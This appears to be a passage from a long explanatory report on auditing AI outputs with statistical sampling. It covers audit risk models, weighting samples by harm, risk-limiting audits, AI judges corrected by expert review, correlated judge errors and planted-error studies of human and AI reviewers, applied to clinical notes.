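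After a failure, the FRC text lets the auditor either ask management to investigate and correct the ledger or carry out further tests. It also requires the auditor to find out what caused the error. If the AI system misread the invoices of one supplier, the auditor may decide to check everything from that supplier. The auditor can treat an error as a fluke and leave it out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work to show that it doesn't affect the other records. A hospital would do well to hold its AI vendor to the same rule, because the vendor can describe any single error as a glitch.

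### Taking credit for other evidence

An auditor with other evidence about the ledger can draw a smaller sample. The PCAOB appendix expresses this as the *audit risk model*:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the acceptable chance that an error as large as the tolerable misstatement remains undetected after all the work. IR, inherent risk, is the chance that such an error arises in the first place. CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's own controls miss it, and AP is the chance that the auditor's other procedures miss it too, such as a comparison with last year's spending. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance left for the sample, so

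TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

The appendix sets AR at 5% and IR at 100%. For the $50 million ledger, the number of clean selections is then −ln(TD) × 100.

| Control risk | Risk that other procedures miss the error | Risk left for the sample | Clean selections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 300 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | about 230 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | about 160 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | about 110 |
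| 10% | 100% | 50% | about 70 |

The model can save a lot of work, but its inputs are judgements. If an auditor puts control risk at 50% when the controls catch nothing, the 110 selections leave an overall risk of 10%, twice the target. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful when one AI system checks another's entries. The PCAOB warns that the model isn't meant to include every factor, and its appendix assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible.

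Auditors can justify a low estimate of control risk by testing the control. Suppose a clerk must approve every entry the AI system makes. In the PCAOB example, finding no missed approvals in a sample of 60 entries supports the claim that the clerk misses no more than 5%, while finding two or more would undermine it. The example doesn't cover finding exactly one. By exact calculation, a clerk who misses 5% of approvals has a 19% chance of showing no more than one miss in 60, well above the 5% to 10% risk the standard uses as an illustration.

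### From dollars to harm

The hospital network applies the same idea to clinical notes by replacing dollars with points for possible harm. Suppose 2,000 of its 100,000 notes record a change of medication and get 50 points each, while the other 98,000 get one point each, for a total of 198,000 points. If the network draws 300 notes in proportion to their points, a note's chance of selection is 300 times its points divided by 198,000.

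| Type of note | Number | Points each | Chance of selection | Average number reviewed | Notes represented by each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication change | 2,000 | 50 | 7.6% | 152 | 13.2 |
| Other | 98,000 | 1 | 0.15% | 148 | 660 |

A simple random sample of 300 would contain about six medication notes. If the lot has 20 severe errors, all in medication notes, the weighted sample has a 79% chance of including at least one, compared with 6% for the simple sample.

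The weighted sample no longer resembles the lot, so the network has to correct its estimates, much as in importance sampling. It divides each finding by the note's chance of selection:

estimated total = sum of (finding / chance of selection) over the reviewed notes

The estimate is unbiased because a note with a finding of y is selected with probability π and adds y/π to the total when selected, so its average contribution is y.

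Suppose physicians find errors in three medication notes and one other note. The weighted estimate is 3 × 13.2 + 660, or about 700 wrong notes, which is an error rate of 0.7%. The unweighted figure, four errors in 300 reviews or 1.3%, estimates the share of all the points that belong to wrong notes, which is the closest equivalent to the misstated share of a ledger.

### Where the comparison breaks down

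An invoice can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount. The upper limit depends on this fact, and clinical notes have no equivalent, since a note worth one point may contain an error that kills a patient. If all 300 notes in the weighted sample are right, the network can conclude that wrong notes account for at most about 1% of the points, or 1,980. There could still be 1,980 wrong notes worth one point each, almost twice the limit after a simple sample with no errors. The calculation also doesn't limit how much harm each wrong note could do.

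The weighting therefore makes severe errors harder to find where nobody expects them. If five of the 20 severe errors are in notes rated at one point, the weighted sample misses all five 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a simple sample. Finding one would also make the estimate useless, because the note represents 660 others and an error that costs $1 million would count as $660 million.

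The problem gets worse as the ratings get lower. A note rated at a hundredth of a point would represent about 66,000 others, and a note rated at zero could never be drawn. ISA 530 and *AS 2315* both require every item to have a chance of selection. The network can meet this requirement by drawing half of its 300 notes with equal chances, so that no note represents more than 667 others. The sample would then include fewer medication notes.

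Even in accounting, sampling by value is likely to miss understatements. If the AI system enters a $100,000 invoice as $1,000, the invoice's chance of selection falls from 60% to 0.6%. If the system skips the invoice, the chance is zero. Auditors deal with this by sampling from other records. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents and checking whether each shipment appears in the ledger.

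Omissions were the most common fault in the Davis notes, and they distort the weights in the same way. If a scribe leaves out a change to a blood thinner, the note looks routine and gets one point. The hospital should therefore assign points from the recording of the visit or the pharmacy's records, and physicians should start there too. This works only for harms that leave a trace in some other record. (An AI judge's suspicion could also set the weights, but it estimates whether a note is wrong, not how much harm an error would do.)

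Errors in a ledger can also cancel out. The FRC text notes that posting a payment to the wrong customer doesn't change the total customers owe, so it may not count as a misstatement in that test. But if a scribe puts one patient's allergy in another patient's file, both patients are in danger even though the number of allergies on record is unchanged.

Tolerable misstatement is a poor fit for severe errors. An auditor can accept $499,000 of scattered mistakes, but a hospital may not be able to accept even one tenfold overdose. Auditors check every item that could exceed the tolerance on its own. Under that rule, the hospital's physicians would have to read every note that might contain such an overdose, which may be feasible for the 2,000 medication notes but not for all 100,000.

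### Auditing an election result

Election officials use a related design to check the winner reported by a machine count of paper ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, a method developed by the statistician Philip Stark, officials draw ballots at random until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count determines the outcome. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome. At a risk limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting one.

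Some voting systems keep a record of how the machine read each ballot, which officials can compare with the paper. Misreading one ballot for the loser as a ballot for the winner changes the margin between them by two votes. If the reported margin is 10% of the ballots and the reported winner actually lost, at least 5% of the records must be wrong, and the chance that 59 randomly drawn ballots would all match their records is less than 5%. The margin corresponds to the tolerable misstatement, and two votes is the most that one ballot can add to the error, just as an invoice's recorded value caps its overstatement. Where officials can check only whole precincts, they can use monetary unit sampling by drawing each precinct in proportion to the largest error it could contain.

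Without individual records, officials can use the betting account described earlier. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, each ballot for the winner multiplies the account by 1.10 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.90. In a tied race the bet is fair, so at a risk limit of 5% officials can confirm the result once the account reaches 20. If the reported result is accurate, this takes about 600 ballots on average, compared with about 15,000 for a result of 51% to 49%.

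The same design could check totals reported by an AI system. Suppose a model reads 100,000 replies to a patient survey and reports that 55% of patients would recommend the hospital and 45% would not. If staff compared 59 replies with the model's codes and all 59 matched, they could confirm that a majority would recommend it. The guarantee depends on their being ready to read all 100,000 replies if the evidence stays weak. Staff would still learn little about whether individual replies were coded correctly, because the model could have miscoded almost 5% of them without changing the outcome. Clinical notes are rarely combined into one reported result, so the method suits surveys and document counts better.

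### What audit regulators say about AI

Some firms now want AI tools to test every transaction, which would eliminate sampling risk. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB member, has a commercial interest in this approach because she works for Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around it. The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* reports that the firm charges 25% less than traditional ones. Her main worries are that AI will produce false output and that people will readily accept it. Both are non-sampling risks, and according to the existing PCAOB standard, an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material error.

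US regulators have mostly adapted general rules. The PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis, published in the Federal Register (2024), deliberately left out matters specific to AI. In November 2025 Ho, then still a board member, said the PCAOB had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The AICPA had issued questions and answers that October on subjects including how to analyse whole populations of records, but RSM's *AICPA issues TQAs on use of technology* (2025) notes that they are not binding. A year later, the AICPA published a practice aid on AI, which advises auditors to establish early in an audit how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, according to Bacudo's *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (2026).

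The IAASB, the international board that writes ISA 530, is revising related standards first. In August 2026 it proposed changes to the standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures (IAASB, 2026). Its work plan sets a target of late 2027 for the final versions. In November the board began a series of guides to AI tools. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes the guides as adding no new requirements.

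The most detailed treatment, the UK FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), notes that an AI procedure may cover an entire population while giving less conclusive evidence about each item than traditional testing. It offers no formula for comparing the two and leaves the tolerable number of faulty outputs to professional judgement.

In one example from the FRC's guidance, a language model reads a company's contracts, looks for signs that revenue may be misstated, and gives each contract a risk score. Auditors then test the contracts above a threshold. The FRC calls these contracts a sample, but the procedure doesn't meet ISA 530's definition of audit sampling because contracts below the threshold have no chance of selection. The results therefore can't be projected to the rest. According to the guidance, the main danger is overestimating how well the tool finds risky contracts,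 and therefore how much assurance it provides.

MindBridge, which sells audit software, complains that the PCAOB's rules in the US also leave open what a low risk score proves. In the FRC example, auditors must watch for signs of trouble in the low-scoring contracts while they test the high-scoring ones. They don't draw a random sample of the low-scoring contracts, although that would measure how many errors the tool had missed.

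## Using an AI judge to save expert reviews

Auditors can use AI scores to choose which outputs to read. The scores can also help them estimate the error rate of the whole lot if experts review a random sample of all the outputs.

Suppose the hospital network gives all 100,000 notes, with the recordings of the visits, to an AI judge, which flags 5,000 as wrong. The network can't report an error rate of 5%, because the judge flags some correct notes and misses some wrong ones. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises a common shortcut, in which developers check that a judge agrees with experts on a small set of outputs, then discard the experts' ratings and rely on the judge from then on. A judge's agreement with experts can vary widely within one task. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the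 conversation, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Correcting the judge's average

Kim proposes *two-stage sampling* instead. The judge scores every output, experts review a random part, and their results correct the judge's average. If a verdict of 1 means wrong and 0 means right, then

estimated error rate = judge's average over all notes + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) over the reviewed notes

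Suppose physicians review 300 notes, 18 of which the judge flagged, and find that eight of the flagged notes and two of the other 282 are wrong. The judge therefore raised ten false alarms and missed two errors, so the correction is (2 − 10)/300, or −2.7 percentage points, and the estimated error rate is 2.3%.

If some notes have a higher chance of review than others, the formula becomes

estimate = average over all notes of [judge + (reviewed/π) × (expert − judge)]

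where "reviewed" is 1 if a physician read the note and 0 otherwise, and π is the note's chance of selection. Dividing by π corrects for uneven selection, as in the sample weighted by harm, so each note contributes judge + expert − judge on average, which is the expert's verdict.

Even a bad judge does not bias the estimate, because its verdicts cancel out on average. If the judge flagged every note, its average would be 100%, and the correction would bring the estimate back to 3.3%, the result of the 300 reviews alone. Statisticians call this estimator *doubly robust* because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are right. The network knows the selection probabilities because it sets them. It would lose this protection against a bad judge if physicians chose which notes to review or skipped the long ones.

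A valid estimate can still be imprecise. Counting each flag as a full error gives it too much weight, since the expert found only eight of the 18 flagged notes in the sample to be wrong. It is better to assign each flagged note an 8/18 probability of error and each unflagged note 2/282. The judge flags 5% of all notes, so the estimate is 5% × 8/18 + 95% × 2/282, or 2.9%. The sample alone gives a higher figure, 3.3%, because it happened to contain 18 flagged notes instead of the expected 15.

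Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) uses the same correction. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on testing a failure rate against an acceptance threshold, explains that the original version gives the judge's verdicts full weight, while later versions choose the weight that minimises the variance. In simulations for *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), the weight approached one for a perfect judge and zero for an uninformative one. Active inference (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) also varies each output's chance of review, for example by sending experts more of the outputs for which the judge's verdict is uncertain.

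Another approach estimates the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, then uses them to estimate the true error rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds limits on how bad the judge can be, which reduces variance when expert labels are scarce but introduces a small bias. An unbiased estimate is easier to defend in a dispute with a vendor.

### How many reviews a judge can replace

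Kim's calculation starts from n*, the number of expert reviews that would give the desired precision without a judge. It also needs R², the share of the variation in expert verdicts that the judge's scores predict, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. If the judge scores N outputs and experts review n of them at random, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

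where σ² is the variance of the expert verdicts. The 1 in the brackets stands for the uncertainty that would remain if experts reviewed all N outputs. The rest is the cost of relying on the judge for the outputs they didn't review. (Kim's more general formula prints n in two places where N belongs, but the sample sizes are right.) Setting the variance equal to σ²/n*, the variance of n* expert reviews, gives

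n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

As the judge scores more outputs, n falls towards n*(1 − R²) but never below it. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, so the minimum is 60 expert reviews. With 2,000 judged outputs, 65 are enough. The table applies the formula to other judges.

| R² | Reviews needed, 400 judged outputs | Reviews needed, 2,000 judged outputs | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
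| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Even a mediocre judge saves some reviews, but a judge that predicts little can't make up for it by scoring more outputs.

The network must estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it, the network will plan too few reviews. If the pilot gives 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews provide the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a conservatively low value. The method also treats the experts' ratings as correct, so it can't correct for errors the experts miss.

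Experts can save more reviews by reading a larger share of the outputs in groups where the judge's predictions are less accurate. In Kim's example, there are two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best allocation is 33 reviews in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total, whereas reviewing the same share of both would take about 102. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%, when R² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%.

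### Choosing between judge and expert for each output

Kim sets the number of reviews in advance. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, extend Wald's sequential test so that it also chooses who checks each output. Their procedure, called SCALE, decides between an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate:

1. Collect a fixed pool of outputs.
2. For each output, either ask an expert directly or ask the judge first.
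3. After the judge reports, send the output to an expert with a probability that depends on the report and on which conclusion the evidence favours so far.
4. Stop when the running score reaches either of its limits. If the pool runs out first, decide with a test of fixed size.

Ham and colleagues simulated this for error rates of 10% and 20%, with a judge that flags 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. Such a judge flags 26% of all outputs at the lower error rate and 32% at the higher one, so each flag adds ln(0.32/0.26), or 0.21, to the score. An error found by an expert adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, which is more than three times as much. When an expert checks an output that the judge has scored, the expert's verdict replaces the judge's contribution.

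In the simulations, collecting an output cost one unit and having the judge score it cost another. The table compares SCALE with whichever was cheaper, using only experts or using only the judge.

| Cost of one expert review | Change in total cost with SCALE |
|---|---|
| 2 | +0.15% |
| 5 | −19.74% |
| 10 | −36.37% |
| 20 | −20.96% |
| 50 | about 0 |

These figures are for a 1% risk of each kind of wrong decision. With an expert cost of 10 and both risks cut to 0.01%, the saving rose to 39.16%. The savings are in total cost, which includes collecting the outputs, so a 36% saving doesn't mean 36% fewer expert reviews.

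The simulations also assumed that everyone knew the judge's accuracy exactly. This assumption matters most when experts are expensive, because SCALE then relies almost entirely on the judge. If the judge's accuracy on correct outputs fell from 80% to 74%, the judge would flag 31% of outputs in a lot with 10% errors, close to the 32% it would flag in a lot with 20% errors at its original accuracy. The test would then probably reject a good lot.

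When the AI judge's accuracy is unknown, Ham and colleagues add a pilot study, in which experts review outputs until they have found enough right ones and enough wrong ones. They also widen the test's limits to allow for the remaining uncertainty. At an error rate of 1%, finding 50 wrong outputs would take about 5,000 expert reviews, which could easily be more than SCALE saves.

### Certifying a complete set of labels

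A legal team that has to hand over a million coded emails needs a code for each one, not just an estimated error rate. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a way to label a full dataset while limiting the share of labels that are wrong. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a small sample, which the method uses to calculate an upper bound on the labelling error at each possible uncertainty threshold. The team keeps the model's labels that score below the chosen threshold and sends the other items to experts. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) points out that the guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, so a particular label may still be wrong.

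The savings depend on whether the model is uncertain about the items it gets wrong. The more often it is wrong when confident, the more items must go to experts to keep the guarantee, until the method saves no reviews.

This guarantee suits email codes better than verdicts on clinical notes. If 1% of the notes are wrong, a judge that marks every note correct mislabels only that 1%, so it meets a 1% limit without finding any errors.

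### Why savings shrink for rare errors

Even if a judge always catches 90% of wrong notes and mistakenly flags 5% of right ones, its R² is lower when errors are rarer. If every note has the same chance of expert review, R² is also the largest share of reviews that the judge can save.

| True error rate | Notes flagged | Flagged notes that are wrong | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% | 0.56 |
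| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 0.015 |
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0015 |

As errors become rarer, the number of false alarms hardly changes, so a flagged output is less likely to contain an error. At an error rate of 1%, the judge can save at most 13% of the reviews, and at 0.1% it saves almost none.

If the estimator gave each flag full weight, the network would need nearly five times as many expert reviews as it would without a judge. That figure is for this judge and an error rate of 1%, and it follows from a variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which studies a different correction, also finds that a corrected judge beats experts alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true rate.

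Reviewing flagged notes at a higher rate helps much more than you would expect from Kim's 12.9%. Kim's formula assumes that expert verdicts vary equally in every group, but they vary far more among flagged notes, 15% of which are wrong, than among unflagged notes, about 0.1% of which are wrong. To match the precision of 1,000 random reviews, the network needs about 870 reviews if every note has the same chance of selection, but only about 270 with the best split, which is 110 flagged notes and 160 unflagged ones.

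However, this saving depends on the judge catching as many errors as assumed. There is an 84% chance that the 160 unflagged notes contain no errors, in which case the estimate leaves out every error the judge missed. This omission hardly matters if the judge really catches 90% of errors, but 160 clean reviews can't confirm that it does. They are compatible with about 1,750 wrong notes among those the judge didn't flag.

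### What remains among the unflagged notes

Suppose physicians read all 5,000 flagged notes in the original lot, find that 450 are wrong, and correct them. They then review a random sample of 299 of the 95,000 unflagged notes and find no errors. The upper bound on the error rate among the unflagged notes is 1%, so up to about 950 of them may still be wrong. Without the judge, finding no errors in a random sample of 299 notes from the whole lot would have given the same 1% bound, or up to about 1,000 wrong notes.

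The judge has helped to correct 450 notes but has barely changed the bound. The bound depends on how many unflagged notes physicians draw at random, so reading more flagged notes doesn't tighten it.

If the network knew that the judge catches 90% of errors, it could infer that about 50 remain. But the clean sample can't rule out 950 remaining errors. In that case the judge would have caught only 450 of 1,400, or 32%, so the network can claim only that the judge catches at least about a third. To rule out more than 50 remaining errors, the network would have to review about 5,500 unflagged notes and find no errors, and that is more than the number of flagged notes. Litigants have the same problem when they sample the documents that their software set aside.

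Planting errors, as with the pharmacist, would measure the judge's catch rate with fewer expert reviews, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the scribe's own errors.

### Errors that the judge and the scribe share

A judge that uses the same speech recognition as the scribe will probably make the same transcription errors and pass the note. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A hospital that upgrades both its scribe and its judge may therefore have fewer errors overall, but the judge may miss a larger share of them.

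Shared errors don't bias the two-stage estimate, because the random reviews include them in proportion to their number. But they lower R² and are concentrated among the unflagged notes.

Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.391, or 4.1, so the nine provide about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on about 51 items in 1,000, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation among ten judges was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Greater accuracy did not necessarily make their errors more independent.

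These two studies compared judges with each other. The hospital needs to know how often a judge repeats the errors of the model whose work it checks, and neither study measured that.

Using a different kind of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that their errors were also correlated, so passing items from one kind to the other gained little. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, treats agreement among judges as evidence that either the label is right or the judges share a bias. A hospital can tell which is true most directly by having physicians review some of the notes on which all the judges agree.

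### How much the riskiest outputs leave out

An organisation with too few experts may have them read only the outputs with the highest risk scores. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) provides a rare estimate of what that leaves unread. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked them by a preliminary risk score that combined how unusual the passage was, how far the translation seemed to depart from the source, and how much it differed from the other two translations.

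Metzger then took the 500 riskiest translations and a random sample of 500 from each of five lower bands. A panel of three language models labelled the errors and could consult a published human translation. Major errors materially changed the meaning, for example by reversing a negation or omitting something essential. The last column scales the results up to each whole band.

| Risk band | Translations | Major errors in the sample | Estimated major errors |
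|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 1.8% | 167 |

A reader who starts at the top of the list finds major errors almost ten times as often as in the whole corpus. But the 500 translations ranked riskiest contained only 140 of an estimated 1,363 major errors, about a tenth. The bottom fifth of the ranking contained more major errors than the top 500 because it included 9,295 translations, enough for even a low error rate to produce many errors.

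Reviewers can find more errors with a better score. When three strong models rated each translation without seeing the human version, the worst-rated 10% of the 3,000 sampled translations contained 81.6% of the major errors. However, the same three models had supplied the error labels, so shared mistakes could have inflated this result.

Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations as a check and found major errors in 91. The 50 translations that the strong models rated worst included 43 of those 91, or 47.3%. Even a perfect ranking could have caught only 55% with 50 reviews. The 50 rated worst by a panel of models from the same class as the translating models, with none rating its own work, included 33. Metzger warns that a project may already use the strongest available models to translate, which would leave no stronger model to judge the results.

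The figure of 1,363 also depends on the panel's labels. The panel found major errors in 85 of the 91 translations where Metzger did, but also in 32 where Metzger did not. Metzger chose the 500 to include difficult cases and didn't use them to correct the total. A two-stage estimate would have used a random sample to make that correction.

### Risk and the value of a review

Finding an error does little good if the reviewer can't correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by

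review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

They tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately altered to be wrong, and could review 144. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%, the lowest share possible with 144 reviews. But the available evidence could correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. After corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking.

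The value ranking favoured errors that are easy to fix. It selected nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim, so it left more serious errors behind. With each error weighted by its impact, the unreviewed share rose from 54.9% to 66.8%.

Park and colleagues at the company Tynapse set the weights for impact and ease of correction by hand. A wrong number got an impact of 1 and a correction score of 1.00, while a wrong conclusion got 3 and 0.20, so at equal risk the wrong number ranked higher. Raising the inputs to the correction scores by 0.2 removed the weighted ranking's advantage over the risk ranking. The repairs also followed fixed rules, so the test doesn't show what human reviewers would have corrected.

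A hospital would need different weights. An omitted drug allergy may take a physician half an hour to confirm, but it deserves review before ten misspelled clinic names. If the physician can't confirm it, the hospital can still warn the patient's doctor, which Park and colleagues' measure doesn't count.

As with the FRC's low-scoring contracts, neither ranking can be used to estimate the error rate among the notes below the cutoff. A network that can do 1,000 reviews could use 700 on the notes where a review is worth most and the other 300 on a random sample of the rest, to bound the error rate among them.

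## Experiments on how often reviewers miss errors

A random sample of unflagged notes bounds their error rate only if the physicians who read them notice the errors. If they notice only a share s of the errors, which is their *reviewer sensitivity*, the zero-error formula takes p × s in place of p:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s)

| Reviewer sensitivity | Clean reviews needed to rule out a 1% error rate | Upper bound after 300 clean reviews |
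|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 0.99% |
| 90% | 332 | 1.1% |
| 70% | 427 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 598 | 2.0% |
| 27% | 1,109 | 3.7% |
| 12% | 2,495 | 8.3% |

At a sensitivity of 27%, the hospital network's 300 clean reviews would be compatible with about 3,700 wrong notes in the lot of 100,000, not 1,000. The network can't detect this problem from the sample alone, because a physician who misses an error files the same verdict as one who reads a correct note. The second-to-last row of the table is close to what experiments have found for human peer reviewers, and the last row is close to what they have found for two language models.

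### Planted errors in medical trials

To measure sensitivity, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know, so they usually plant the errors. Schroter and colleagues did this in 2008 with three published reports of randomised trials. They removed the authors' names, added nine major and five minor errors, and sent the papers to 607 peer reviewers for the *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, the average reviewer found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), depending on the paper. Press reports of a later rerun give 27% for the same reviewers, perhaps because that figure also counts minor errors.

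Reviewers differed in how many errors they caught. The average was 2.58, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same chance of noticing each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4.

Reviewers also miss naturally occurring errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Training doesn't seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper with or without training, so haste is not an obvious explanation.

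In October 2026, a group led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California published a preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. The group gave the 2008 papers to 15 language models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors and the weakest found more than half, according to the Polish technology site Geekweek. Because the models might have memorised the old papers, the researchers also used 58 trials published in 2026, and the best result there was 99%. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, according to Гоменюк (2026) in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article on the Russian science site N+1. Anthropic makes both graders and Claude Opus 5.5, and a fixed key reduces the room for favouritism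 but doesn't rule it out.

The comparison with human reviewers is uneven. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection and stop reading. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking. The models can also apply reporting standards that were not yet common in 2008.

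This objection also matters for clinical notes. If a note's only error is a wrong dose, the physician won't have stopped checking at an earlier flaw, so their sensitivity may be well above 27%. But the physician has only one chance to notice that the note is faulty, whereas a reviewer with a 29% chance of noticing each of nine independent errors would find at least one 95% of the time and correctly judge the paper to be faulty.

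### Why catch rates vary so much

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested language models as reviewers. He inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning manuscripts and checked that a reader could detect each one. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to check each manuscript's claims against its results, tables and figures. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls where the tables show it rising. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

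The age of the models probably explains much of the gap between 12% and 96%, but the errors and the instructions also differed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, varied these factors in one experiment. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning and tested 12 AI reviewers. Given the same prompt, three leading models had catch rates that differed by about 50 percentage points. On the astrophysics papers, replacing a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's catch rate from 11.9% to 37.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 60.5% to 61.3%.

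Most reviewers caught more of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues classed as more severe, by which they meant more blatant. A mild error might be a changed sign in a minor term, and a severe one might be a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100. An error in a clinical note can be harmful without being blatant, since a dose of 50 milligrams looks as ordinary as a dose of 5.

Access to the source also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In astrophysics, the reviewer that had to retrieve the cited papers caught 46.7% of the false statements about those papers, and no other reviewer caught more than 26.7%. Retrieval gave no such advantage in machine learning, where the models seemed to have learned more of the literature. Physicians who audit clinical notes likewise need the recordings.

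Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best of 11 AI systems caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions. Omissions were also the most common fault in the Davis notes, so an average catch rate from papers with mostly altered text could greatly overstate how many of an AI scribe's errors reviewers would catch.

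| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 peer reviewers | Nine major errors in each of three trials | 29–33% |
| Rust's group, as reported by Geekweek | 15 language models | Errors in the same three trials | Over half to 96% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 12 AI reviewers | 357 in 30 papers | 1.7–81.1% |
| Litvak | 11 AI systems | 100 in ten papers | 30–71% |
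| Alharbi | Two older models | 145 in 55 manuscripts | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to check |

### False alarms when errors are rare

Reviewers also mark correct outputs as wrong. If they do this to a share f of the correct notes, then

reported error rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 1% of 10,000 notes are wrong, and physicians notice 70% of the errors but also wrongly object to 5% of the correct notes. They would report 70 real errors and 495 false ones. The reported error rate would be 5.65%, more than five times the true rate, and about seven in eight reports would be false. A zero-error plan would be useless with these physicians, because even a perfect lot would have only about a one in five million chance of passing 299 reviews without an objection.

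False alarm rates of this size are realistic, at least for AI reviewers. In the Rust group's test, models reported faults in 14% to 29% of cases to which the researchers had added no errors, according to Geekweek, though some of those faults may have been real. A harsh reviewer can still have low sensitivity. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 75.6% of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection. When he planted one flaw in each article, the models detected only 17.0% to 60.5% of the flaws.

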